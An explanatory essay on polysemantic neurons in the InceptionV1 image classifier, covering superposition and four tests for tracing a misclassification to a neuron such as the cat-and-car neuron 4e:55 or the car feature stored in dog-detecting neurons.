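# Polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 and whether they explain misclassifications

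## InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons and what counts as tracing an error

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and great white shark. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented the design, and an ensemble of seven such networks won that year's ImageNet classification challenge. InceptionV1 is long obsolete as a classifier, but researchers kept using it because it is small enough to study neuron by neuron and because, according to *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020), it still seemed the best network for producing readable pictures of what neurons respond to, though nobody had explained why.

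Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a car can activate a neuron that also serves as evidence for a cat, the network might label some cars as cats for that reason. The neuron's existence doesn't show that this ever happens on a real photograph, which needs separate evidence.

### From pixels to a label

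The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across it, and at every position each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. A step called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The outputs of one filter over all positions form a grid called a channel, and "neuron" in this literature usually means a whole channel. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's channels.

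InceptionV1 has a few plain convolutional layers followed by nine Inception modules. Szegedy and colleagues built each module from four parallel branches that take the same input: 1×1 filters, 3×3 filters, 5×5 filters, and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Extra 1×1 filters save computation by reducing the number of channels before the larger filters. The module then stacks the channels of all four branches into one output. *Summit* (2019) explains that interpretability researchers treat these nine outputs as the network's main layers and name them mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. So 4e:55 is channel 55 of mixed4e. That layer has 832 channels, each on a 14×14 grid, so 4e:55 has 196 values for each image, one per position.

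At the top, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels of mixed5b over its 7×7 grid. A last linear layer turns the averages into one score per class:

score(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) · pₖ

Here pₖ is the average of channel k, w(c, k) is the weight from that channel to class c, and b(c) is a constant. The highest score decides the label. (A final step, softmax, converts scores into probabilities without changing their order.)

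The margin of an error is the score of the wrongly predicted class minus the score of the true class. The network misclassifies the image when this margin is positive. Anyone with the trained network can calculate how much a neuron in mixed5b contributes to the margin by multiplying its average activation across the image by the difference between its weights for the two classes. This calculation doesn't work for a neuron in mixed4e, because its output passes through two more modules with their own ReLUs. The sure way to learn its effect is to change its value and run the rest of the network again.

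Szegedy and colleagues published only top-5 results, which count an answer as right when the true class is among the five highest scores. By that standard, a single network given one crop of each image failed on 10.07% of the 50,000 validation photographs. Others have since measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first answer, on various copies of the network. PyTorch's *googlenet* documentation gives 69.778% (15,111 errors). OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained models, lists 69.81% (15,095 errors) and 68.928% (15,536 errors) for two other copies. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reported 69.146% (15,427 errors). Each copy therefore leaves a little over 15,000 errors to explain. In about 9,900 of the PyTorch copy's errors, the true class was still among the top five.

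### Which InceptionV1?

The name InceptionV1 covers several sets of weights, and the difference matters for work on single neurons. The Circuits articles, which the online journal Distill began publishing in 2020, studied one trained TensorFlow model. Their neuron numbers don't identify the same neurons in a GoogLeNet trained from scratch, because training starts from random weights and nothing in it fixes which channel takes which role. Swapping two channels within a branch, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves the network's scores exactly the same. Channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats and cars in the Circuits model, may respond to neither in another copy.

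Copies under one name can differ in accuracy too. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compared 35 architectures across public model collections, and for 12 of them the top-1 accuracy differed by more than 0.96 percentage points. Some copies also differ in design. For instance, the network in *Visualizing Transfer Learning* has batch normalisation, a rescaling step that the 2014 version lacks.

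Even moving the same weights from one software library to another can change how a network behaves. To get the exact network of the Circuits articles in PyTorch, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared the version in a library called Lucent with the TensorFlow original. Lucent's port had small differences in local response normalisation, an early step that scales a channel down when neighbouring channels are strongly active. Gorton found that these differences "significantly modify model behavior" and submitted a fix. Because the step is near the input, the differences affect all later layers. The unrepaired port may therefore produce wrong labels that the original network never does, so anyone tracing an error has to start by stating which weights and code they used.

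### Polysemantic, multifaceted, in superposition

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the Circuits series, described as polysemantic the neurons that respond to multiple unrelated inputs. Having several triggers is not enough to qualify. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to a dog's head whether it faces left or right. Over three layers the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one per direction, which inhibit each other, and then joins them in a neuron that responds to either. Such a neuron is multifaceted. Its cases differ, but they are cases of one thing. (The glossary of Olah and colleagues makes "multifaceted" the wider term and treats polysemantic neurons as a special case. For the study of errors the contrast is what matters.)

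When the dog-head neuron fires on a spaniel facing right, later layers correctly receive the information that a dog is present. A cat-and-car neuron firing on a car gives them an ambiguous signal that only the activity of other neurons can resolve. Whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated is partly a human judgement, though. A neuron may track a property that the investigator has no word for, and it will then seem to respond to unrelated things.

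The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the image, such as the presence of a wheel, and the network represents it as a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons of a layer. A layer of n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A layer that stores more than n features must therefore let some of their directions overlap.

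The cost of the overlap follows from a short calculation. In the simplest model, the activity of the layer is a sum, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i on this image and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. A later neuron that reads feature j takes the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The first term is the true value. The rest is interference, the false reading that other features cause because their directions overlap with vⱼ. In an invented example, the directions for "car" and "dog" have a dot product of 0.3, so a photograph with a car at strength 10 and no dog gives a dog reading of 3.

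The false reading does no harm if the later neuron has a threshold of 4, because its ReLU then cuts the reading to zero. The threshold also takes 4 off every genuine dog reading, a loss that Shi and colleagues describe for readouts of this type in general. A car at strength 20 would produce a false reading of 6, which exceeds the threshold, and the combined interference from several weaker features might exceed it too. Olah and colleagues, who found a car feature spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs, reasoned that the network can still retrieve the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Training penalises the mistakes that interference causes, so the damaging combinations should be rare in ordinary photographs, though not necessarily absent.

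This account is a model. Nobody knows the true list of features in a trained network or their directions, so researchers have to estimate both from the network's activity or weights, and the estimates don't capture everything.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent "cat" along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron activates for both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic when inspected alone. But the layer has as many dimensions as features, and the two directions are at right angles, so the interference term is zero. The features are just rotated off the neuron axes. Because of cases like this, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features and how well a later readout can recover them, not by the behavior of single neurons. The example still holds if the layer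 applies a ReLU. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so a car gives (0.71, 0) and the two patterns overlap, but a later neuron that subtracts the second value from the first still responds to cars and not to cats.

Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does very little to explain misclassifications, because later layers may separate the features it mixes. Interference may also be spread across so many neurons that none of them looks strikingly polysemantic by itself.

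### Four tests for a trace

To trace a wrong label to a polysemantic neuron is to make a causal claim about one image. It takes four tests to support it:

1. Response: on this image, the neuron responds to the unrelated thing.
2. Effect: that response raises the margin.
3. Correction: removing only that response restores the right label.
4. Rivals: texture, context and label faults do not explain the error as well.

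The response test requires the photograph itself. A common shortcut is feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an artificial image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Geirhos and colleagues showed how poorly such images can reflect a network's behaviour on photographs. They added a small circuit to the last layer of an InceptionV1 so that the visualisation for each class showed the object of another class, and top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They also found that ordinary networks, without this tampering, largely process visualisations along different paths from natural images. A visualisation with both whiskers and headlights is a good reason to suspect a neuron, but it is not evidence that the neuron responded to the headlights in a given photograph. The neuron's grid of values for that photograph can help, since a response to the headlights should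 appear where the car is.

The effect test compares the margin with and without the response. A neuron can fire strongly and leave the margin unchanged, or even lower it, depending on the weights in the layers above. A correlation between the neuron's activity and a type of mistake does not show whether the response affects the margin. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale. They place a successful probe, which shows only that some information is present in the activity, near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening and measuring what changed.

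If the wrong class leads the true class by a margin of 2.0 and removing the response reduces that margin by 0.3, the response contributed to the error but did not decide it. To correct the error, the true class must end up with the highest of all 1,000 scores. Beating the original wrong class is not enough, because a third class may take over. It is also hard to remove only the response that contributed to the error. The usual intervention, ablation, removes or replaces a neuron's activity, and setting a cat-and-car neuron to zero everywhere also deletes any legitimate response to a cat in the same picture. If an image has a tiny margin, almost any disturbance may change its label, so a correction is weak evidence unless other disturbances of similar size fail to produce it.

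The remaining alternative explanations are texture cues and context cues. A texture cue is a surface pattern, such as fur or stitching, that the network uses as evidence for a class. A context cue is a background or accompanying object that often appears with the class. Both can mislead a network even if each of its neurons responds to only one feature. When such a cue activates a polysemantic neuron, the investigator still has to show that the neuron's mixed responses caused the error, since a neuron that detects only fur might have led to the same wrong answer.

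Faulty labels are a different problem. ImageNet gives each photograph one correct label, although many photographs contain more than one object. If a photograph shows a dog leaning out of a minivan, the label may be the dog's breed while the network answers "minivan". A neuron that responds to both dogs and cars could be highly active on this picture, but a simpler explanation would be that the network named the other object.

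### Natural errors and manufactured ones

The validation errors counted above are natural errors, meaning wrong labels on photographs altered only by routine resizing and cropping. Researchers can also cause errors deliberately by pasting an object into a photograph, generating a whole image by optimisation, or making small pixel changes chosen to alter the label. The four tests also apply to these images, and the first three are often easier to pass because the experimenter knows exactly what went into the image.

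A manufactured image can prove that a mixed neuron can lead to a wrong label, but it doesn't show how many ordinary photographs are misclassified this way, or whether any are. Images built to excite a neuron can also push it well outside its normal range. Geirhos and colleagues note that feature visualisations usually produce substantially larger activations than natural images. In the readout formula, this means that an inflated aᵢ multiplies an overlap that would have been harmless at ordinary strength.

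## Neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars

Much of the evidence about 4e:55 comes from generated images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) generated pictures for every channel of InceptionV1 and used 4e:55 as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Its pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. In the 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues wrote that the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and referred readers to the 2017 article for more detail. That article covers the neuron in one sentence, a caption and some pictures. It doesn't report activation values or how many photographs of each kind activate the neuron.

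Both descriptions include cars, but the 2020 one leaves out the foxes listed in 2017 and adds cat legs. Both are people's interpretations of images, so exactly which animal features the neuron responds to is uncertain.

### How the neuron came to light

Feature visualization starts from random noise. A program calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's average activity, adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. They therefore also shifted, rotated and rescaled the image a little at every step, which removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

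One run usually produces a single extreme example, which can hide everything else the neuron responds to. To get around this, they generated several images together and rewarded them for being different. For each image, the program records which channels of a layer are active in the same places:

G(i, j) = Σ (channel i) · (channel j), summed over all positions

The diversity term compares these tables of numbers for every pair of images a and b:

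D = − Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs with a ≠ b

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same pattern. The program maximises D along with the neuron's activity, so each image has to excite the neuron in a different way. For 4e:55, some images showed animals and others showed cars.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from each other, can add unrelated details such as eyes. This neuron is thought to respond to cats' eyes, so any eyes in its images may be artifacts. Their article also shows dataset examples, which are existing photographs that activate the neuron, and the diversity term does not affect those.

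### Do cats and cars share something?

Olah and colleagues denied that the neuron detects a property common to cats and cars. They argued that its visualizations show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler shared feature.

*What are polysemantic neurons*, an AISafety.info article, explains that if the neuron detected sleekness, images generated to excite it should include other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. The article says researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons and found only cats and cars, but it doesn't cite one. The diverse visualizations are a small version of this test.

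A car has two headlights above a grille, so the neuron might respond to a face-like layout that cats and cars share. Its response to cat legs is evidence against this explanation, because a leg has nothing resembling a pair of eyes. That evidence isn't conclusive, since the neuron could respond to face-like layouts and separately to furry legs.

In the 2017 article, a plain visualization of another neuron, 4a:143, looked like the top of a dog's head. The diverse versions included some without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture, and the dataset examples broadly confirmed this. One of them was a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. Someone who saw only "dogs and a spoon" might have called the neuron polysemantic. Nobody has reported a similar resemblance for 4e:55, and car bodywork isn't much like fur, so the best reading is still that cats and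 cars are unrelated. But this reading rests only on visualizations and dataset examples, which is less evidence than there is for some other claims about this network. For curve-detecting neurons, Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of argument, including synthetic test images and an inspection of the weights. The later Circuits article *Curve Detectors* also argued that those neurons have no meaningful second function, partly by classifying dataset examples at different levels of activation.

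### Which doubts about the evidence apply

The claim that some cat pictures and some car pictures both activate 4e:55 strongly is fairly safe, because anyone with the weights can repeat the measurement. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how informative such pictures are for InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with generated references and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The new photographs came from the extremes of each channel's range, so the result supports conclusions only about strong responses.

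Coherent groups of examples can mislead in another way. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in a language model. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons) and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. The patterns also changed with the collection of text. One neuron seemed to detect historical events in one collection and questions about the meaning of songs in another.

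If the same holds for images, finding a cat group and a car group doesn't prove that 4e:55 is a natural unit of the network, since an arbitrary direction might have produced equally tidy groups. InceptionV1 seems less prone to this, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single neurons do. This doubt matters little for explaining errors, because the next layer multiplies the value of 4e:55 by its weights whether or not the neuron is a natural unit. The dependence on the collection is also a smaller worry, because the errors to be explained are on ImageNet photographs.

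Geirhos and colleagues made visualizations show the wrong objects by tampering with the model, but nobody tampered with the Circuits model, so that result is no reason to distrust the pictures of 4e:55. More relevant is their check on an ordinary InceptionV1, which compared the activity caused by a class's visualization with the activity caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and then the score rose. The check used visualizations of the 1,000 output classes, where the correct meaning of each unit is known, so it doesn't directly test a channel in mixed4e. It does mean that a generated car front may excite 4e:55 by a route through the network that real cars don't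 use. The dataset examples are the main protection against being misled by this.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing which image activates it most is not enough to predict its response to a new image, even roughly. This is the most serious problem for tracing errors, because a misclassified car may not be among the photographs that activate 4e:55 most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the top images matter in ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on the 50,000 validation photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and the top 100 for about 1.5%. These photographs had more effect than an equal number chosen at random would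 be expected to have, but nearly all of the effect came from the rest of the validation set.

A neuron can also respond to different things at weaker activations. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responded to flowers. Its top nine images did not show this response, but generated images partly revealed it. So 4e:55 might also respond to things that nobody has listed, and its behaviour at moderate activations is unknown.

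Feature visualizations also give people little help in working out what caused a unit to respond to a particular photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann 2021), people predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activity. They were right 68% of the time with visualizations and 60% without. An investigator can test directly whether a car's headlights activated 4e:55 by covering them and measuring the change in the neuron's activity.

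### What errors the neuron would cause

If 4e:55 caused errors, the network should misclassify some photographs of cars as cat classes such as tabby or Egyptian cat, and some photographs of cats as car classes such as sports car or minivan. If the neuron also responds to foxes, as reported in 2017, some errors should involve fox classes too. In the misclassified photographs of cars, the neuron should be active where the car is, and covering that area should lower the score of the cat class relative to the car class.

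A shared neuron doesn't automatically produce this pattern, because it may support both answers at once. On a photograph of a car, let g(cat) and g(car) be the amounts by which one unit of 4e:55's activity raises the two class scores. For a small response a, the neuron changes the margin of the cat class over the car class by about:

a · (g(cat) − g(car))

Suppose the neuron's response is 10, g(cat) is 0.05 and g(car) is 0.08 (invented numbers). The neuron then adds 0.5 to the cat score and 0.8 to the car score. This lowers the cat score's margin over the car score by 0.3, which helps the network classify the car correctly. If the two g values were swapped, the neuron would raise the margin by 0.3 and push the network towards the error.

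The formula also shows that mistaking cars for cats and mistaking cats for cars need separate explanations. If g(cat) and g(car) were each constant across images, a neuron that pushed cars towards cat classes would also help the network recognise cats, so it couldn't cause the reverse error. The ReLUs in the later layers make these values vary between images, so both errors are possible, but proving that the neuron causes one would be little evidence that it causes the other.

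Confusions between cats and cars aren't enough to implicate the neuron either, since some of the photographs may contain both.

### How later layers can tell the two apart

Later neurons never read 4e:55 alone. A neuron in mixed5a can draw on every channel of mixed4e, and other channels should respond differently to a cat and a car. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, explain the principle with two hypothetical neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces. Neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. The only thing they have in common is the car wheel, so a later car neuron can add their outputs and use a threshold to ignore either one by itself. With invented strengths of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it works like this:

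| Picture contains | A | B | Sum | Output of the car neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cat ear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dumbbell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat ear and dumbbell | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 (false) |

The last row, which is not part of their example, shows how the scheme can fail. If a cat ear and a dumbbell both fall within the later neuron's receptive field, it responds as if a car were present. Negative weights can give further protection against errors. A later cat neuron might add 4e:55 to a fur detector and subtract a wheel detector. To be mistaken for a cat, a car would then have to activate 4e:55 while its wheels were out of view.

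Some evidence suggests that the combined activity of a layer distinguishes different things. Black and colleagues grouped similar patterns of activity across the channels of the PyTorch version of InceptionV1, not the Circuits model, and found that most groups contained one kind of thing, such as a particular type of animal. OMahony (2023) used clustering to split a neuron that responds most to peacocks and vans into two directions, one for each concept. Sparse autoencoders are meant to make such separations for a whole layer. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied them to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, though to study how features are distributed among the branches. If a layer's activity contains the information needed to separate cats from cars, later layers could use it, but nobody has shown that they do so on every photograph.

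### No ablation and no traced error

Neither the 2017 article nor the 2020 essay reports removing 4e:55 or identifies a photograph that the network mislabelled because of it. Two web searches for the neuron by name found no such experiment or image elsewhere, but they could have missed an obscure one.

The researchers had the means to run the experiment. Olah reported in the slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that removing InceptionV1's detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. That removal caused errors by deleting useful information, whereas tracing a misclassification to a neuron requires correcting an existing error by deleting a misleading response.

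Neuron 4e:55 has only a partial result on the first of the four tests, the response test. It responds to both cats and cars, but the test concerns a particular misclassified photograph, and nobody has put one forward. Without such a photograph, there is no margin to measure for the effect test, no label to restore for the correction test and no specific error for which to compare rival explanations. The neuron is a plausible cause of errors between cats and cars, but no error has been traced to it so far.

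## The car feature stored in dog-detecting neurons

The published descriptions of 4e:55 cover what activates it, but not the connections that make it respond to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues traced some of the connections behind a mixture of cars and dogs elsewhere in InceptionV1. Their account leads to a definite prediction about which photographs the network should misclassify.

### From wheels and windows to a car

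The circuit begins in mixed4b with three neurons, 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491, which between them respond to the windows, wheels and bodies of cars. In the next layer, 4c:447 combines their outputs to detect cars.

A connection between two neurons in these layers is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so it can encode where a part should be as well as which part. The connection from the window detector excites 4c:447 when there are windows at the top of the area it covers, and the connection from the wheel detector does the same for wheels at the bottom. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah added that the neuron responds to bodywork anywhere in its area, but especially in the lower part. He called the result a "very simple, crude recipe" for a car.

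Anyone with the trained network can check the weights, but the names of the neurons are interpretations. In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared the weights to a program's code and the feature visualizations to its variable names. Misnaming a neuron makes the explanation wrong but doesn't change what the network computes.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues found the same four neurons without relying on large weights. They ran the network on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, they multiplied the earlier neuron's activity by the later neuron's sensitivity to it, then kept the neurons with the highest scores. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained copies of a network, so the match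 also suggests that they used the same weights as the Circuits articles.

### What happens in the next layer

In mixed4d, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have passed the signal on to another neuron that responds only to cars. The essay's figure links to three of the dog neurons, 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417.

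Olah said in the interview that each of these neurons contributes only a little to representing a car. A researcher who looked at the photographs that most strongly activate one of them might therefore see only dogs and miss the car response.

Rajaram and colleagues found additional car-detecting neurons in all three layers they searched, including mixed4d. Some of these may also respond weakly to other things, but they probably give a later layer better information about cars than the dog neurons alone would. The later layer could use that information to correct for a car's effect on the dog neurons.

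It is also unclear how much the car signal in the dog neurons affects the network's classifications. Rajaram and colleagues retrained a copy of InceptionV1 on composite images and removed groups of neurons from it. Removing the neurons with the largest weights had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas removing the ones their method selected had a large effect. A large weight from 4c:447 to a dog neuron would therefore be weak evidence that cars affect whether the network classifies an image as a dog.

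### Why the network might mix cars with dogs

Olah and colleagues described polysemantic neurons as "in some sense, deliberate". Neuron 4c:447 already responds to cars alone, and the mixing with dogs comes one layer later, so an inability to separate cars from dogs can't be the reason for it. Mixed neurons would be hard to avoid if the network detected both through the same tangled series of steps.

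"Deliberate" here means that training favoured the mixture, since a network has no intentions. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixture saves neurons for more important tasks. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and telling them apart takes a lot of neurons. In the interview, Olah suggested more tentatively that the network may have little left to compute about cars at that stage and is just storing the information.

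Both explanations are plausible, but the circuit shows only that the network mixes the features after separating them. Showing that the mixture is useful would require comparing the network with one that has the same number of neurons but keeps cars and dogs apart. Some of the connections might also be left over from the random starting weights because removing them would have helped little during training.

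### The prediction about dogs and cars together

The explanation based on saving neurons assumes, as mentioned earlier, that cars and dogs do not appear together. An appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference that help explain why this matters. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the network has to detect that the other is absent. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to detect both and estimate their strengths correctly.

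If two unrelated features each appear in 1% of photographs, about 2% of photographs contain exactly one of them and only 0.01% contain both. Training therefore has many more opportunities to correct interference that occurs when one feature is present than interference that occurs when both are. Dogs are common in ImageNet, where they make up roughly a tenth of the classes, so storing a car feature in dog-detecting neurons does little harm mainly because photographs of dogs seldom include cars.

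*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar preference in small networks trained on artificial data. When two features never occurred together, the networks tended to store them in opposite directions. When features always occurred together, the networks tended to store them at right angles, where they do not interfere.

The simplest version of their model stores two features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reads them out as the positive parts of h and −h. This works perfectly when only one feature is present. If both appear at strength 1, h is zero and both readouts are zero too, so both features are missed. A layer that ends in a ReLU, like those in InceptionV1, can't use this exact arrangement because its neurons' outputs are never negative. A car on its own can only raise the activity of a dog neuron, so the more likely mistake is a false or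 exaggerated dog signal.

This gives a prediction that Olah and colleagues did not test. If cars and dogs interfere, the network should make more mistakes on photographs that show both than on similar photographs that show only one. The effect should also depend on where they are, since a neuron's response is local. A dog leaning out of a car window should cause more interference than a dog at one edge of the picture and a car at the other. (The difference might be modest, because neurons this deep in the network respond to large areas of the image.)

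Even if the prediction is right, this one mixture may explain very few errors. If dogs appeared in 10% of the 50,000 validation photographs and cars independently in 2%, about 100 photographs would contain both. Even if the network got all of them wrong because of interference, they would make up less than 1% of its roughly 15,000 errors. The real number of such photographs could be higher or lower, and the network may mix many other pairs of features.

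### How interference appears and disappears

An invented layer with four neurons shows why the later readout matters so much. It represents three breeds of dog and a car:

- Dog A adds 1 to neuron 1, dog B adds 1 to neuron 2, and dog C adds 1 to neuron 3.
- A car adds 0.5 to each of the four neurons.

Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are polysemantic, since each responds to a breed of dog and to cars. A later neuron detects dog A by firing when neuron 1's activation is above 0.6. Dog A gives an activation of 1, which makes the detector fire. A car gives 0.5 and a faint dog-like cue, such as a patch of fluffy material, gives 0.3, so neither triggers the detector alone. Together they give 0.8, and the detector fires even though there is no dog.

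In this layer, neuron 4 responds only to cars, so the detector can subtract its activation from neuron 1's. The car's contributions to the two neurons then cancel, and the reading for the car and the cue falls to 0.3. A real dog A beside a car still gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The subtraction removes the error even though the neurons are as polysemantic as before.

Now add a fifth feature, a boat, which adds 1 to neuron 4. The same subtraction causes a new mistake. A real dog A beside a boat gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the detector misses the dog. A better choice is to subtract the average of neurons 2, 3 and 4, which handles the car and reduces the damage from the boat:

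| Picture contains | Neurons 1 to 4 | Neuron 1 alone | Minus neuron 4 | Minus average of 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and faint cue | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 (false dog) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dog A and boat | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 (missed dog) | 0.67 |
| Dogs A and B and boat | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 (missed dog) | 0.33 (missed dog) |

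With the last readout, the detector gets every picture right except the one with two dogs and a boat. If such pictures are rare in the training data, fixing this error would barely reduce the training loss.

Before the boat was added, the layer had four features in four neurons, and each possible pattern of activity corresponded to only one combination of features. By the strict definition that Elhage and colleagues use, this was not superposition, even though the directions for cars and dogs overlapped. (Superposition in this sense means that WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions.) With the boat as a fifth feature, different combinations can produce identical activity. A car at full strength gives 0.5 in every neuron, and so do dogs A, B and C and a boat, all at half strength. No readout can tell these two cases apart, so it can only favour the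 more common one, which here is almost certainly the car.

Mixing car and dog features in the same neurons can cause misclassifications, but whether it does depends on the weights connecting those neurons to later layers and on which objects appear together in photographs.

Cancellation also makes it easy to misjudge what a mixed neuron does. In the example, a car pushes the corrected dog detector up by 0.5 through neuron 1 and down by 0.5 through neuron 4. Someone who measured only the first path would conclude that cars make the network detect dogs. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same InceptionV1 feature. They warn that superposition can produce this combination even if the image contains nothing related to the feature, because the inhibition may only be cancelling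 interference. The effect test avoids the mistake of measuring only one path, because the final margin includes both.

### Why a dog in a car is a poor test by itself

Counting the network's mistakes on photographs of dogs in cars could give misleading support for the prediction. Each photograph has a single label, which may name either object, as in the earlier example of a dog leaning out of a minivan. A high error rate could therefore include photographs in which the network recognised both objects perfectly but ranked the unlabelled one first.

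Some mistakes would be more informative, such as naming a dog breed when the photograph shows a car and no dog, or naming the wrong breed for a dog in a car but the right one once the car is covered. Even these could have other causes, since a car may hide part of the dog or make it small in the picture. A fair comparison would include dogs beside objects that don't activate the dog neurons, with similar sizes and amounts of overlap.

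Adding an object to an image can also disrupt a network without involving polysemantic neurons. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), researchers pasted objects into photographs and ran programs that locate and name objects. After they pasted in a bear, some programs reported new objects, including a chair, a car and a knife. The researchers suspected "feature interference", but used the term to mean that evidence from an object's surroundings gets mixed into its score.

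### Has anyone run the test?

A single web search found no test of the co-occurrence prediction in InceptionV1, which is weak evidence that none exists. Some related experiments show what such a test might involve.

Rajaram and colleagues' composite images avoid the labelling problem because the correct label names both objects. Each image places photographs from two ImageNet classes side by side on a plain background, with a label such as "tabby-pajama". When the researchers blocked the sports-car circuit on pictures of a sports car and a loafer, the retrained network still recognised the loafer but spread its answers across all the classes that included a loafer. Blocking the circuit therefore removed one object from the network's answer and left the other. The experiment doesn't test whether the two objects interfere with each other, and because the photographs never overlap, these images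 would be only a mild test of the car-and-dog prediction. The retraining may also have changed how the network mixes features.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) comes closer to the question, though it studies a model that handles both images and text. Using artificial pictures of coloured shapes, the researchers tested the hypothesis that if one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", the model may confuse a red circle with a green square. For each pair of features, they measured how much the neurons overlapped and how often the model's internal representation of a picture was closer to the average for the wrong feature. This design can show whether overlap and confusion are correlated, but to show that overlap causes confusion, they would have to change the overlapping neurons and measure the effect. The model may also still correctly label a picture whose internal representation is closest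 to the wrong average.

### The four tests

As evidence for the response test, the weights show how a car can activate dog-detecting neurons. No one has reported as much about the origin of 4e:55's mixed responses. Olah and colleagues did not present a misclassified photograph for either case.

Nobody has measured how the car signal in the dog neurons affects the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. The nearest result comes from Rajaram and colleagues, who replaced the activity in their car circuit with activity from a photograph of a banana. This changed the network's output on sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen by other methods. The result confirms that the circuit helps the network recognise cars, but it doesn't show that the circuit makes the network predict dogs.

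No one has reported removing the car signal from the dog neurons while leaving their response to dogs intact, as the correction test requires. The rivals test requires a specific error, and no one has traced one to the car-and-dog circuit, so the circuit remains a possible cause of errors.

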